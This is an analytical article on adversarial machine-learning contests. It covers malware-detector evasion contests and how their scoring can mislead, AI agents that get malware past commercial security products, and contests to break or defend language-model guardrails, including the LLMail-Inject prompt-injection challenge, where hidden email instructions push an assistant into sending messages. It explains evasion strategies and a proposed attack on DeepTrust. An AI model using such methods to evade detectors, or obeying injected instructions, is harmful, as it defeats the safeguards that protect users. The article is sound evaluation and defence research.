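| Defence | False alarms (50 allowed) | No changes | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes | Track 2, 100 changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepTrust | 49 | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% | 77.7% |
| SecSVM | 22 | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
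| SVM-CB | 41 | 75.4% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 4.9% |
| C-PCT | 20 | 59.6% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 35.8% |
| DREBIN | 18 | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

DeepTrust won Track 1 with a TPR after 100 changes that was 3.7 times that of SecSVM, although it still missed four in five malicious apps. Besides DeepTrust and the baselines, the track included only C-PCT and two versions of SVM-CB, which had identical results. The organisers had helped write the papers behind SecSVM, SVM-CB and C-PCT.

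The results also depended heavily on which attack the organisers used. C-PCT caught far fewer malicious apps than SecSVM after 100 changes in Track 1, but three times as many in Track 2. DREBIN narrowly beat DeepTrust to win Track 3, but caught none of the 1,250 malicious apps after 100 changes in Track 1.

In Track 2, DeepTrust missed only eight of the 979 apps it had caught before the attack, but this may be due as much to the attack as to the defence. The attack program discarded changes that caused build errors, but Scano and colleagues showed that apps which build and install may still not work.

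### How DeepTrust reaches a verdict

DeepTrust uses two neural networks with the same structure but different training. The team gave the stronger one intensive adversarial training, in which a network learns from malware that a program has altered to fool it. The program changed up to 100 features per app, choosing those that most increased the network's error. For this network, the team also averaged each true label with a random forest's estimate, so a malicious app that the forest rated 0.8 had a training target of 0.9 instead of 1. The weaker network had milder adversarial training, kept the true labels, and raised fewer false alarms.

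The system checks each app in this order:

1. If the strong network's score is at least 0.78, it flags the app.
2. Otherwise, if the weak network's score is at least 0.5, it flags the app.
3. Otherwise, if an anomaly detector finds that the app resembles benign apps, it accepts the app.
4. Otherwise, it returns to the strong network and flags the app if that score is at least 0.5.

(The paper doesn't define which values of the anomaly detector mean "unusual". With the opposite reading, step 3 would accept apps because they looked unusual.)

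Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues argue that this cascade is harder to attack than an average of several models. An attacker can lower an average without fooling every model in it. In the cascade, only one model supplies the final score, and the attacker doesn't know which.

Together, these steps mean that an app passes only if both networks accept it. The strong network's threshold is 0.5 for unusual apps and 0.78 for the rest. DeepTrust's verdicts therefore work much like those of PEberus, which flagged a file if any of its detectors did. The cascade adds a score that switches between networks as the attacker alters the app.

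DeepTrust passed the admission test because it used a higher threshold for ordinary-looking apps. Its strong network alone raised 85 false alarms, well over the 1% limit. The team adjusted the thresholds by hand until the system was under the limit, with 49 false alarms in 5,000 apps. A defence with a true rate slightly above 1% could get the same result by chance. All entrants also had the benign test apps, so they could see how close they were to the limit.

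SecSVM used less than half of its false-alarm allowance and could probably have caught more with a lower threshold. The unused allowance is unlikely to explain most of DeepTrust's lead, since SVM-CB raised 41 false alarms and still caught only 2.3% after 100 changes.

### Could the switches hide a weakness?

Suppose an attacker is altering an app that the anomaly detector classifies as unusual. The strong network scores the current version, A, at 0.75 and the weak one at 0.51. To evade detection, the attacker has to bring both scores below 0.5.

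| Version | Strong network | Weak network | Score the attacker sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| D | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Versions B and C are both closer to evasion than A. But B fools the weak network, so the system returns to the strong one and the visible score jumps to 0.75. A program that keeps the lowest scores will discard B and has no basis for selecting C over A. It may still reach D by luck, since a genetic algorithm tries many combinations, but the scores do little to guide it there.

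A defence can thus look strong because it steers the search away from inputs that would evade it, even if there are many of them. This also happens with gradient-based attacks, where researchers call it gradient masking. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) lists gradient masking among the most common reasons for mistaken claims of robustness.

The published results don't settle how far this applies to DeepTrust. After 100 changes, the strong network alone caught 155 of the 1,250 malicious apps, the weak one alone caught 54, and DeepTrust caught 249. So for at least 40 apps, the program fooled each network separately but not DeepTrust. Fooling both networks with the same 100 changes may really be harder, or the switches may have misled the program. At least part of the robustness doesn't come from switching, because the strong network has no switches and still caught more than twice as many apps as SecSVM,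 though with nearly four times as many false alarms.

An experiment in the same paper compared the cascade with averaging, using each to combine an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one. After 25 changes, the cascade caught 40.1% of the malware and averaging caught 21.3%. But the cascade also raised 83 false alarms, against 26 for averaging, so a fair comparison would first have set both to the same false positive rate. After 100 changes, the cascade caught 132 apps, only seven more than its adversarially trained network caught alone.

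Switches can also make evasion easier. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) studied a system that checks files with signatures, then a static model, then a sandbox. Files that the static model classifies as clearly benign skip the sandbox. This saves time, but it lets an attacker avoid the sandbox by fooling the static model. The researchers found that this filtering made the whole system easier to attack.

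DeepTrust has a similar weakness in step 3, where an app that looks ordinary can pass with a strong-network score of 0.77. This may be why DeepTrust caught fewer apps after 25 changes than the strong network alone did (541 versus 588).

A direct test would take little effort. An attacker with access to both networks could minimise the sum of their scores and ignore the score that DeepTrust returns. In the example, the sums for A to D are 1.26, 1.24, 1.11 and 0.98, so each step towards evasion lowers the sum. If DeepTrust still caught about 20% of the malware after 100 changes, the case that the switches had only misled the search would be much weaker. Under the contest's rules, the attacker already knows the model, and the team has published its code. Nobody appears to have published such an attack.

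### When a new attack arrives

The competition's attack was fixed, so entrants could prepare for it. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues chose their training settings partly by how much malware each candidate network caught after the contest's own attack with 25, 50 and 100 changes. The rules allowed this, but it means Track 1 tested DeepTrust on an attack the team had used to tune it. However, the adversarial training itself used a different, gradient-based method, and it still helped against the genetic algorithm.

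Other defences have withstood existing attacks but done badly against a new one. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) studied PAD-SMA, an Android defence that had kept its accuracy above 83% against 15 attacks that could make unlimited changes. Their new attack evaded it 94.56% of the time with unlimited changes and 89.79% of the time with 50 changes.

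Much of the robustness measured earlier was due to poor attacks. Gradient methods often produce fractional changes, such as 0.4 of a permission, which the attacker must round to 0 or 1. When Jafari and Shameli-Sendi kept an existing attack but improved the rounding, its success rate against PAD-SMA rose from 8.25% to 36.82%.

They distinguish oblivious attacks, which ignore any extra detector that looks for altered inputs, from adaptive ones, which try to evade it as well. An adaptive attack minimises

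L_malware + C × L_altered,

where the first term falls as the app looks more benign to the malware detector, the second falls as it looks less altered to the extra detector, and C sets the balance between them. The test proposed above for DeepTrust applies the same idea to two networks.

McFadden and colleagues built an attacker that learns from experience by training on a surrogate detector. At each step, it chooses whether to add another piece of a harmless app or query the target, which returns only a label. It loses one point for each piece added and each failed query, and gains enough from a successful evasion to outweigh both. With at most twenty queries per app, it evaded seven types of detector 78.8% of the time on average, including cases where the surrogate and target had quite different designs.

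Testing a detector against a single attack can be misleading. An existing attack called APG, which could use the same pieces as the new attacker, evaded a detector called DRMD only 25.2% of the time when the surrogate was of the same type. The new attacker succeeded 90.2% of the time. A contest that used only APG would have ranked DRMD as very robust.

Training a detector against one attack doesn't necessarily protect it from others either. A detector trained against APG was over five times more vulnerable to the new attacker than one trained against that attacker. The second detector's protection also shrank when attackers could use pieces that the defender hadn't trained on. The team calculated how each piece would affect the features but did not run the altered apps, so some of them might fail a behaviour test.

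In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) repeatedly retrained a Windows malware classifier on files produced by one automated attacker. This cut the attacker's evasion rate from as much as 90% to between 0% and 1.89%. They call this near-total immunity, but the result needs some caution because the final test used the same attacker.

### Attacking a defence that nobody has seen

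Entrants in the Robust Malware Detection Challenge, held in 2019 at the data mining conference KDD, designed their own attacks and defences, but neither side could see the other's work before submitting. Verwer, Nadeem and colleagues (2020) count nine teams in *The Robust Malware Detection Challenge and Greedy Random Accelerated Multi-Bit Search*. They seem to mean nine entries (four attacks and five defences), because one team from Delft University of Technology won both tracks.

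The challenge represented each Windows program as 22,761 zeros and ones, each showing whether the program imports a particular function. Attackers received 3,800 malicious programs and could change zeros to ones, but not the reverse, since removing a function might break the program.

The winning method, GRAMS, uses a network's gradient to estimate which changes would most increase the network's error. It makes the eight most promising changes at once. If the error rises, it keeps them and tries 16 more; if not, it tries four. It keeps doubling or halving the number until even a single change doesn't help. For the attack track, the Delft team also restarted the search from random points that resembled benign programs. For the defence track, the team trained a network on the altered programs that GRAMS produced.

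The table gives the share of malicious programs that evaded each defence. The white-box column shows the result of the best of three standard attacks that the organisers ran with full access to the defence.

| Defence | Unaltered malware | White-box attacks | GRAMS, blind | Elastic net, blind | Two other blind attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AME-AT | 5.8% | 6.3% | 44.3% | 29.6% | 0% |
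| Random choice of networks | 6.8% | 8.5% | 27.2% | 6.2% | 0% |
| GRAMS | 8.0% | 9.7% | 4.7% | 2.6% | 0% |
| Non-negative, small | 10.8% | 10.8% | 3.7% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Non-negative, large | 5.4% | 5.4% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |

Fixed attacks can make a classifier look more robust than it is, as they did with AME-AT, a mixture of several networks. Three standard attacks with full access to AME-AT evaded it hardly more often than unaltered malware did, so an organiser who had used only those would have judged it very robust. GRAMS evaded it 44.3% of the time with no access to it. When a blind attack does so much better than attacks that follow the model's gradients, those gradients are probably misleading.

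Attackers also looked weak because they could not see their targets. Two attacks that evaded an undefended network over 94% of the time never evaded any of the five defences. The Delft team's attack evaded a GRAMS defence 16% of the time in the team's own tests, but only 4.7% of the time in the contest. The team attributes the drop to the hidden target and to the longer training of the submitted defence.

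The organisers ranked each attack by its lowest evasion rate against any defence. GRAMS won with 2.0%, but unaltered malware would have scored 5.4%. Two of the defences were non-negative networks, which are monotonic, so the best option against them was to leave the malware unchanged.

The large non-negative network let less malware through than TU Delft's defence in every column except the last, where neither let any through. TU Delft's *Victory at the Robust Malware Detection Challenge* nevertheless presents the team's defence as the most robust. The organisers declared the two joint winners because the Delft defence did better on a combined measure that also counts false alarms.

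Unlike the Android competition, the KDD challenge prevented defenders from training against the exact attack that would test them. But its attackers received no feedback and could not adapt. MLSEC was more realistic for both sides, because defenders didn't know the attacks in advance and attackers could respond to what they found.

### AI agents as attackers

An AI agent, meaning a language model that can run programs and act on the results, might combine some advantages of people and software. *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors* (2025) used two agents against classifiers that read DREBIN features, with one agent proposing changes and the other analysing the results. They succeeded up to 97% of the time with about three attempts per app, and adversarial training lowered their success by more than 30% on average. These were feature-space attacks, so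 the figures don't measure how many working apps would have evaded detection.

*BypassGym* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents under conditions much closer to those of MLSEC, against six commercial security products running on real Windows systems. In each run, an agent received a test payload and had up to ten rounds to produce a program that could run the payload without the product blocking or stopping it. BypassGym also checked that the payload still worked. Agents succeeded in 71 of 90 runs, although all five language models were small and inexpensive. Against the most resistant product, 5 of 15 runs succeeded.

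A run counted as a success even if the product raised an alert, as long as it didn't intervene. That is reasonable if nobody reads the alerts in time, but too generous to the attacker in a contest between classifiers, where an alert counts as a detection.

The agents improved after a failure when they received detailed feedback, but not when they learned only whether they had passed or failed. A contest that gives attackers only hard labels might therefore understate the agents' ability. The attacker built by McFadden and colleagues did well with labels alone, but only after extensive practice on a surrogate.

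The agents in *BypassGym* also had a collection of published evasion techniques that gave them workable strategies, so their success is better evidence that they can apply and combine human ideas than that they can invent new ones. Human contestants borrow too, as Mosquera did from the defences of 2020. *Mutate to Bypass* (2026) reports that another system of cooperating agents doesn't yet match the detailed craft of human experts.

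Agents may also be able to write new attacks for particular defences, which the Android competition's program can't do. In *AutoAdvExBench*, an agent broke 18 of 24 image defences written as exercises, but only 9 of 51 taken from real research code. The test dates from March 2025, so it is weak evidence of what current models can do.

### Repeatable or inventive?

An automated attack can be rerun unchanged, which makes results easier to compare across years. Somebody who builds an Android detector in 2027 can run the same attack on the same apps and compare the result with DeepTrust's. In MLSEC, the attackers, files and rival defences changed every year, so the results from 2020 and 2021 are hard to compare. A program also tests strong and weak defences equally hard, whereas human attackers have reason to start with the weakest.

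A fixed program can only make the changes its author thought of. The Track 1 program adds and removes features, so it would never have hidden an encoded program inside another, which is how the Paraná team beat PEberus. If the contest's only attack had been to append text, PEberus would have looked almost unbeatable.

Agents are harder to use as a standard test, because the same agent may succeed in one run and fail in the next. If an agent evades a defence in 30% of runs, there is a 34% chance that three runs all fail and a 3% chance that ten do. Companies also withdraw and replace their models, so a later entrant may not face the same attacker.

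*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) offers a compromise for AI agents that browse the web. Its automated attacker has up to ten rounds against each defence and develops separate attacks for each. An organiser could do the same with malware classifiers, keeping the budget and starting files the same for everyone while letting the attack change with the defence.

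The organiser could also save each successful human or agent attack as code and add it to the next year's fixed test. Saving only the samples would not be enough, because a new defence might recognise them without being any harder to evade. The code could produce fresh samples for each defence, unless the attack depended on a decision that only its inventor knew how to make.

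## How does the design change when the classifier guards a chatbot or coding assistant?

A classifier that guards a language model labels text instead of files. It may check what a user writes, what the model answers, or a document that the model is about to read. The contest organiser still has to decide on accuracy limits, query access and sandbox checks, but must adapt them to text.

| Decision | Malware contests | Language-model contests |
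| --- | --- | --- |
| How accurate must a defence be? | Few false alarms on benign files | Few refusals in harmless conversations |
| What may attackers learn? | They upload a file and get a verdict | They send messages and get replies, or only a report of which steps worked |
| Is the attack still harmful? | A sandbox compares the altered file's behaviour with the original's | A judge decides whether the model broke a rule |

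The sandbox check changes most. A malware contest starts from a file known to be malicious, so the organiser only has to check that the altered version does the same things. A message to a chatbot has no original to compare it with. It does harm only if the model responds badly, so the organiser has to define a bad response and recognise one.

### A moderator in steady traffic

The AI Cyber League most closely resembles MLSEC. AI Village, a community of AI security specialists that runs events at DEF CON, describes a small first run with Singapore Management University and HTX, a Singapore government technology agency. Each team builds a moderator, a service that receives the conversation so far and answers "block" or "allow", and tries to get harmful messages past the other teams' moderators without access to their code. All the moderators protect the same chatbot.

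An attack counts only if the moderator allows it and the chatbot then breaks a rule. Without the second condition, a team could score with messages too garbled for either program to interpret. But that condition also makes the results depend on the chatbot. If the chatbot refuses 95 of 100 attacks on its own, five succeed against a moderator that blocks nothing, and about one succeeds against a moderator that blocks 80%. Using a chatbot that refuses far fewer attacks would separate good moderators from bad ones much faster.

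The organiser streams 5,000 harmless conversations of about 12 steps each to the moderators over two hours. That makes about 60,000 requests, or 500 a minute. A moderator that took five seconds per request, the limit in MLSEC, would have to handle about 42 requests at once to keep up.

When each conversation has 12 requests, it matters whether the organiser counts requests or conversations. An FPR of 1% per request means 600 wrongly blocked requests. If errors are independent, the moderator also interrupts 11% of harmless conversations at least once (1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.11). To interrupt only 1% of them, it would need an FPR of about 0.08% per request. Real errors probably cluster, because each request repeats the earlier messages, so the true share would be lower than 11%.

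Teams get 5,000 harmless conversations in advance to build their defences, and the description suggests that the organiser streams these same conversations. If so, a team could allow exactly those conversations and block everything else. MLSEC prevented this by keeping its holdout set secret.

### Repairs during play

Defenders in MLSEC couldn't change their program after submitting it, but defenders in the League keep running their moderators and may repair them while the attacks continue. AI Village argues that no classifier will ever be perfect, so it matters how long attackers need to find a reliable way through (time-to-bypass) and how long the defender then needs to close it (time-to-respond). The defender must first notice the attack, which AI Village says takes up most of the effort of mature security teams. A simple blocklist can then limit the damage while the team retrains its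 model.

Suppose attackers need B minutes to get through, the defender needs R minutes to repair the hole, and then the attackers start again. In the long run, the defence is open for this share of the time:

R / (B + R)

A defence with B = 60 and R = 40 is open 40% of the time, while one with B = 20 and R = 5 is open 20% of the time. A contest without repairs would favour the first, which lasts three times as long, but the operator of a busy service might well prefer the second.

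The formula assumes that each repair leaves attackers with as much work as before. A blocklist that stops one wording but not its close variants would make the next B much shorter. It also assumes that damage grows with time, which is wrong for a chatbot that guards a secret, because a single leak is enough. SecDim's *AI Wargame at BlackHat Asia in Singapore* announces a game with such chatbots, which the player whose chatbot survives longest wins. That score is a pure time-to-bypass. Van hamme, in *Lessons from the Blue41 x OWASP workshop on breaking AI guardrails*, describes a 2025 workshop where security professionals built guardrails and then attacked each other's. They breached every secret within 40 minutes. (Van hamme's company sells monitoring for AI systems, and the account gives no figures for how many harmless requests the guardrails blocked.)

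Allowing repairs during play also makes new tactics possible. A defender could block everything for five minutes while working on a fix, which would block about 2,500 harmless requests, or 4% of the total. Whether this improves the defender's score depends on the penalty for false positives, and AI Village gives no formula for it. An attacker who finds a way through might save it for the last few minutes, leaving defenders no time to respond. The organiser must also decide whether to tell defenders that an attack has succeeded. If it does, the contest no longer tests whether they can detect the attack themselves, which is the hardest part of the response.

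AI Village does not appear to have published any results. The League is not one of the two competitions in AI Village's programme for DEF CON in August 2026.

### Known defences for an email assistant

LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft contest that ran in two phases from December 2024 to April 2025, has published large-scale results. It concerned prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads, to make the model do something its user didn't ask for. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated assistant that answered questions about a user's inbox. Contestants wrote an email to that user, and succeeded if it got past the defence and made the assistant send a message with specified text to a specified address.

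The organisers chose five defences. The first was a text classifier. The second, TaskTracker, checked the model's internal activity for signs that an email had changed its task. The third used a separate language model to judge whether an email contained an attack. The fourth, Spotlighting, marked the emails as data and told the assistant not to follow instructions in them. The fifth combined the other four. The organisers paired each defence with four inbox scenarios and two assistants, based on the small models Phi-3 and GPT-4o-mini, making 40 targets.

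LLMail-Inject contestants knew which defence they faced and roughly how it worked. They never saw the assistant's reply, but for each email they learned whether the assistant had retrieved it, whether it had escaped detection, whether the assistant had tried to send a message, whether the address was right, and whether the text was right. An attacker can learn much more from these five yes-or-no answers than from MLSEC's single verdict. Failed attempts carried no penalty. *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)*, from Microsoft's security response centre, reports 621 participants and 370,724 submissions in the first phase. It also mentions bonus points for targets that few teams had solved, which gave contestants a reason to try harder ones.

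About 3,000 submissions, or 0.8%, achieved the whole goal. This rate, like the 0.2% that CUJO AI announced for MLSEC, counts every failed attempt before a success. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore prefer the share of teams trying a target that eventually solved it. The second column of the table gives this share for the scenario in which the assistant, running on GPT-4o-mini, also had to find a figure in another email and send it.

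| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Average attempts before first success, all scenarios | False positives on 1,000 real emails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 | 0% |
| Spotlighting | 53% | not given | not given |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 4.0% |
| Language model as judge | 32% | 506 | 5.0% |
| All combined | 17% | not given | 10.0% |

The attempts include only teams that succeeded in the end, so they understate the difficulty, and most of all for the judge.

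The last column complicates the ranking. The organisers had set the detectors to keep false positives below 5% on short test emails, and later ran them on real business emails from the company Enron. Only the text classifier would have met MLSEC's limit of 1%, and it was also the easiest to evade. A user who receives 50 emails a day would lose five of them to the combined defence. (The 10% includes a newer version of TaskTracker. Without it, the combined rate could have been at most 9%.)

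In a later, fairer comparison, Abdelnabi and colleagues adjusted the detectors so that none raised a false alarm on harmless synthetic emails, then reran them on 25,323 emails that had made an assistant try to send a message. The judge caught 99.4%, the versions of TaskTracker between 76% and 95%, and the text classifiers 60% to 68%. So the judge's lead doesn't come only from its higher false positive rate in the earlier comparison, though synthetic emails are an easy test of false positives.

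LLMail-Inject also measured what share of working attacks the defences stopped, which MLSEC could not do. MLSEC never ran files that every model had caught, so nobody knows how many of them still worked. In LLMail-Inject, Microsoft's platform ran the assistant even on emails that the defences had detected. About 21,400 of those emails would have achieved the attacker's whole goal, while about 3,000 others achieved it and escaped detection, so the defences stopped 88% of the complete attacks.

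The same data suggest that emails written to evade detection are less effective. The assistant tried to send a message after 19% of the detected emails but only 4% of the undetected ones. This is partly because blunt instructions are more likely to make the assistant act and are also easier to detect. Spotlighting also contributes to the gap, because it makes the assistant less likely to obey but detects nothing, so all submissions against it count as undetected.

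In the 38 days between the two phases, the organisers blocked earlier attacks and paraphrases of them, updated the detectors, and added warnings to the assistant's instructions. No team got past the combined defences on GPT-4o-mini in the second phase. This is encouraging, but there were only about a quarter as many submissions as in the first phase, and the prize pool had fallen from $10,000 to $6,000. Since the organisers made all the changes at once, it is unclear which one mattered.

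*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attack attempts on 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against each. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones too, but not the other way round. An organiser who wants to reuse attacks should therefore collect them against the most robust model available.

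### Usefulness in the Amazon tournaments

*Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 competition in which five university teams built automated attackers and five others defended coding assistants based on a model that Amazon supplied. Defenders could retrain the model as well as add classifiers, so the results reflect whole systems, not just classifiers. In each tournament, every attacker held 200 conversations with every defender, with at most five prompts in each. After the first tournament, the attacking teams complained that they learned too little from these conversations, and Amazon added 200 unscored ones per pairing for practice. The attack programs could adapt automatically between practice and scoring, but the teams couldn't change them by hand.

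An assistant that refuses every request can't write harmful code. Amazon had no pass-or-fail limit to exclude it, and instead reduced a defender's score according to how much usefulness it had lost:

score = D × (U / 100)⁴

Here D is the percentage of conversations in which the defender resisted attack, and U is its usefulness as a percentage of the original model's, capped at 100. When U is near 100, a 1% drop in usefulness lowers the score by about 4%. In the first tournament, a defender that resisted 87.1% of attacks but kept 74.66% of its usefulness scored 27.1. It finished behind a defender that resisted 50.3% and lost no usefulness. In the second tournament, a defender with D = 79.2 and U = 100 narrowly beat one with D = 86.6 and U = 97.45.

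Defenders learned from this quickly, as the averages for the five teams show. Each tournament had 5,000 conversations.

| Tournament | Attacks resisted | Usefulness | Score | Conversations with vulnerable code | Conversations with malicious help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 68.8% | 89.8 | 48.1 | 967 | 587 |
| 2 | 67.3% | 97.1 | 59.9 | 1,378 | 237 |
| 3 | 73.2% | 98.4 | 69.4 | 1,039 | 178 |

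Sahai and colleagues write that the defenders became consistently safer. The share of attacks they resisted rose only slightly, and most of the gain in their score came from usefulness. But the attackers were also improving, so resisting even the same share of attacks would have been progress.

The third tournament shows how much a ranking can depend on scoring details. The third-place defender lost 250 of its 1,000 conversations, but 119 of those losses were technical failures that counted as successful attacks. Excluding them would have raised its score from 72.3 to 82.1, level with the winner's. Even with the failures included, it would have come first if defenders had been ranked by their worst result against a single attacker. Its most successful attacker beat it in 38.5% of conversations, compared with 44.5% for the official winner and 65.5% for the runner-up.

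Rankings also changed a lot between tournaments. Defenders trained on the attacks that had beaten them, so an attacker who did well in one tournament was likely to do worse in the next. This gave teams a reason to hold back their best methods. Sahai and colleagues suggest more frequent tournaments, or a continuous one with a weighted average of the results. The finals added eight experts, who attacked the assistants by hand and chose the winners after discussion. Amazon's *Pushing the boundaries of secure AI* names PurpCorn-PLAN from the University of Illinois as the best defender and PurCL from Purdue University as the best attacker.

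### Is a refusal the same as a false positive?

Organisers can count a file classifier's false positives by checking how many benign files it flags. Lost usefulness is harder to measure in an assistant, which can refuse outright, answer half the question, or write worse code than it could have. Amazon measured usefulness partly by running tests on the code and partly by asking a language model whether the assistant had avoided the question.

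U falls both when a model refuses harmless tasks and when it becomes less able to do them. Suppose the original model solves 80 of 100 harmless tasks. One defender's model refuses four of those 80, while another refuses none but has become slightly worse at programming and fails four. Both solve 76 and get U = 95, which cuts their scores by 19%. An FPR would distinguish the two. Because U is measured against the original model, it also leaves out any refusals that the original already made.

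As with malware, the choice of harmless inputs matters a great deal. Amazon started with general questions about security and ordinary coding tasks. It later disguised harmless tasks in the same ways attackers disguised harmful ones, so that defenders couldn't refuse everything that looked like an attack. Some test conversations began with a malicious request and continued with a harmless one, to catch assistants that kept refusing. Defenders still overfitted to the tests, and Amazon struggled to produce new ones fast enough.

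Sahai and colleagues recommend giving attackers part of this work. Amazon's *Call for Proposals* for the 2026 edition asks attacking teams to build simulated harmless users too, and defenders to build malicious ones. SECRET had similarly suggested that MLSEC contestants score whenever a classifier flagged their benign files. By contrast, Amazon's attackers earn more when the assistant builds a useful application for their simulated user, so they have reason to write requests that no assistant would refuse. They also get credit for making the user behave like a person, which may weaken that incentive. Amazon planned to announce the winners in October 2026 but does not appear to have published any tournament results.

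### Judges instead of sandboxes

LLMail-Inject needed almost no judgement to score attacks, because a program checked whether the assistant had tried to send the right text to the right address, much as VMRay's sandbox looked for known traces. Such a check is easy to run and hard to dispute, but it works only for goals that an organiser can define exactly. Its results can also vary between runs, because language models choose their words partly at random. An email that works once may fail the next time, just as malware in a sandbox may leave different traces on each run.

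Amazon's goals were broader, and it used two kinds of judge. The first was a program called CodeGuru, which searched the assistant's code for known weaknesses without running it. An attack succeeded if CodeGuru found a weakness of at least medium severity. One of the most common findings in the third tournament, with 254 cases, was code that set no time limit for a connection, which is poor practice but far from a working attack. Defenders could also use CodeGuru during development, and one team rewarded its model for code that passed. A defender may therefore have learned to satisfy CodeGuru without making its code equally safe against other weaknesses.

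If CodeGuru found nothing, three security experts read the conversation and decided by majority vote whether the assistant had helped with malicious activity. To save them from analysing every program, Amazon told them to judge the request instead. If the request was malicious and the assistant answered with any Python code, even a harmless decoy, the attack succeeded. This rule depended on the intent behind the request, which a sandbox check ignores.

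The counts of malicious help are minimums because the experts read only the conversations in which CodeGuru found nothing. In the third tournament, the experts did not read 1,039 of the conversations.

Majority votes reduce errors but don't remove them. If three experts are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. The experts in the third tournament had about 3,800 conversations to read, so that error rate would produce over 100 wrong verdicts, while the official count of conversations with malicious help was only 178. Sahai and colleagues do not appear to report how often the experts agreed.

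Language models are much cheaper judges, and they can be accurate on narrow questions. Abdelnabi and colleagues used one to label whether submitted emails were attempted attacks, and 198 of the 200 labels they checked by hand were correct. Judging whether an attack did harm is harder. A model is also a risky judge when the defence is a similar model, because both may miss the same things. If an attack fools both, the contest records no violation and credits the defence for an attack it missed.

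The 2026 rules make Amazon's contest more like a sandbox check. According to Amazon, attack programs try to exploit weaknesses in the finished web applications, and automated tests and people then score the findings. An exploit that works on a running application is much better evidence of a weakness than a warning from CodeGuru. This testing can still miss weaknesses that no attacker exploited in the time available.
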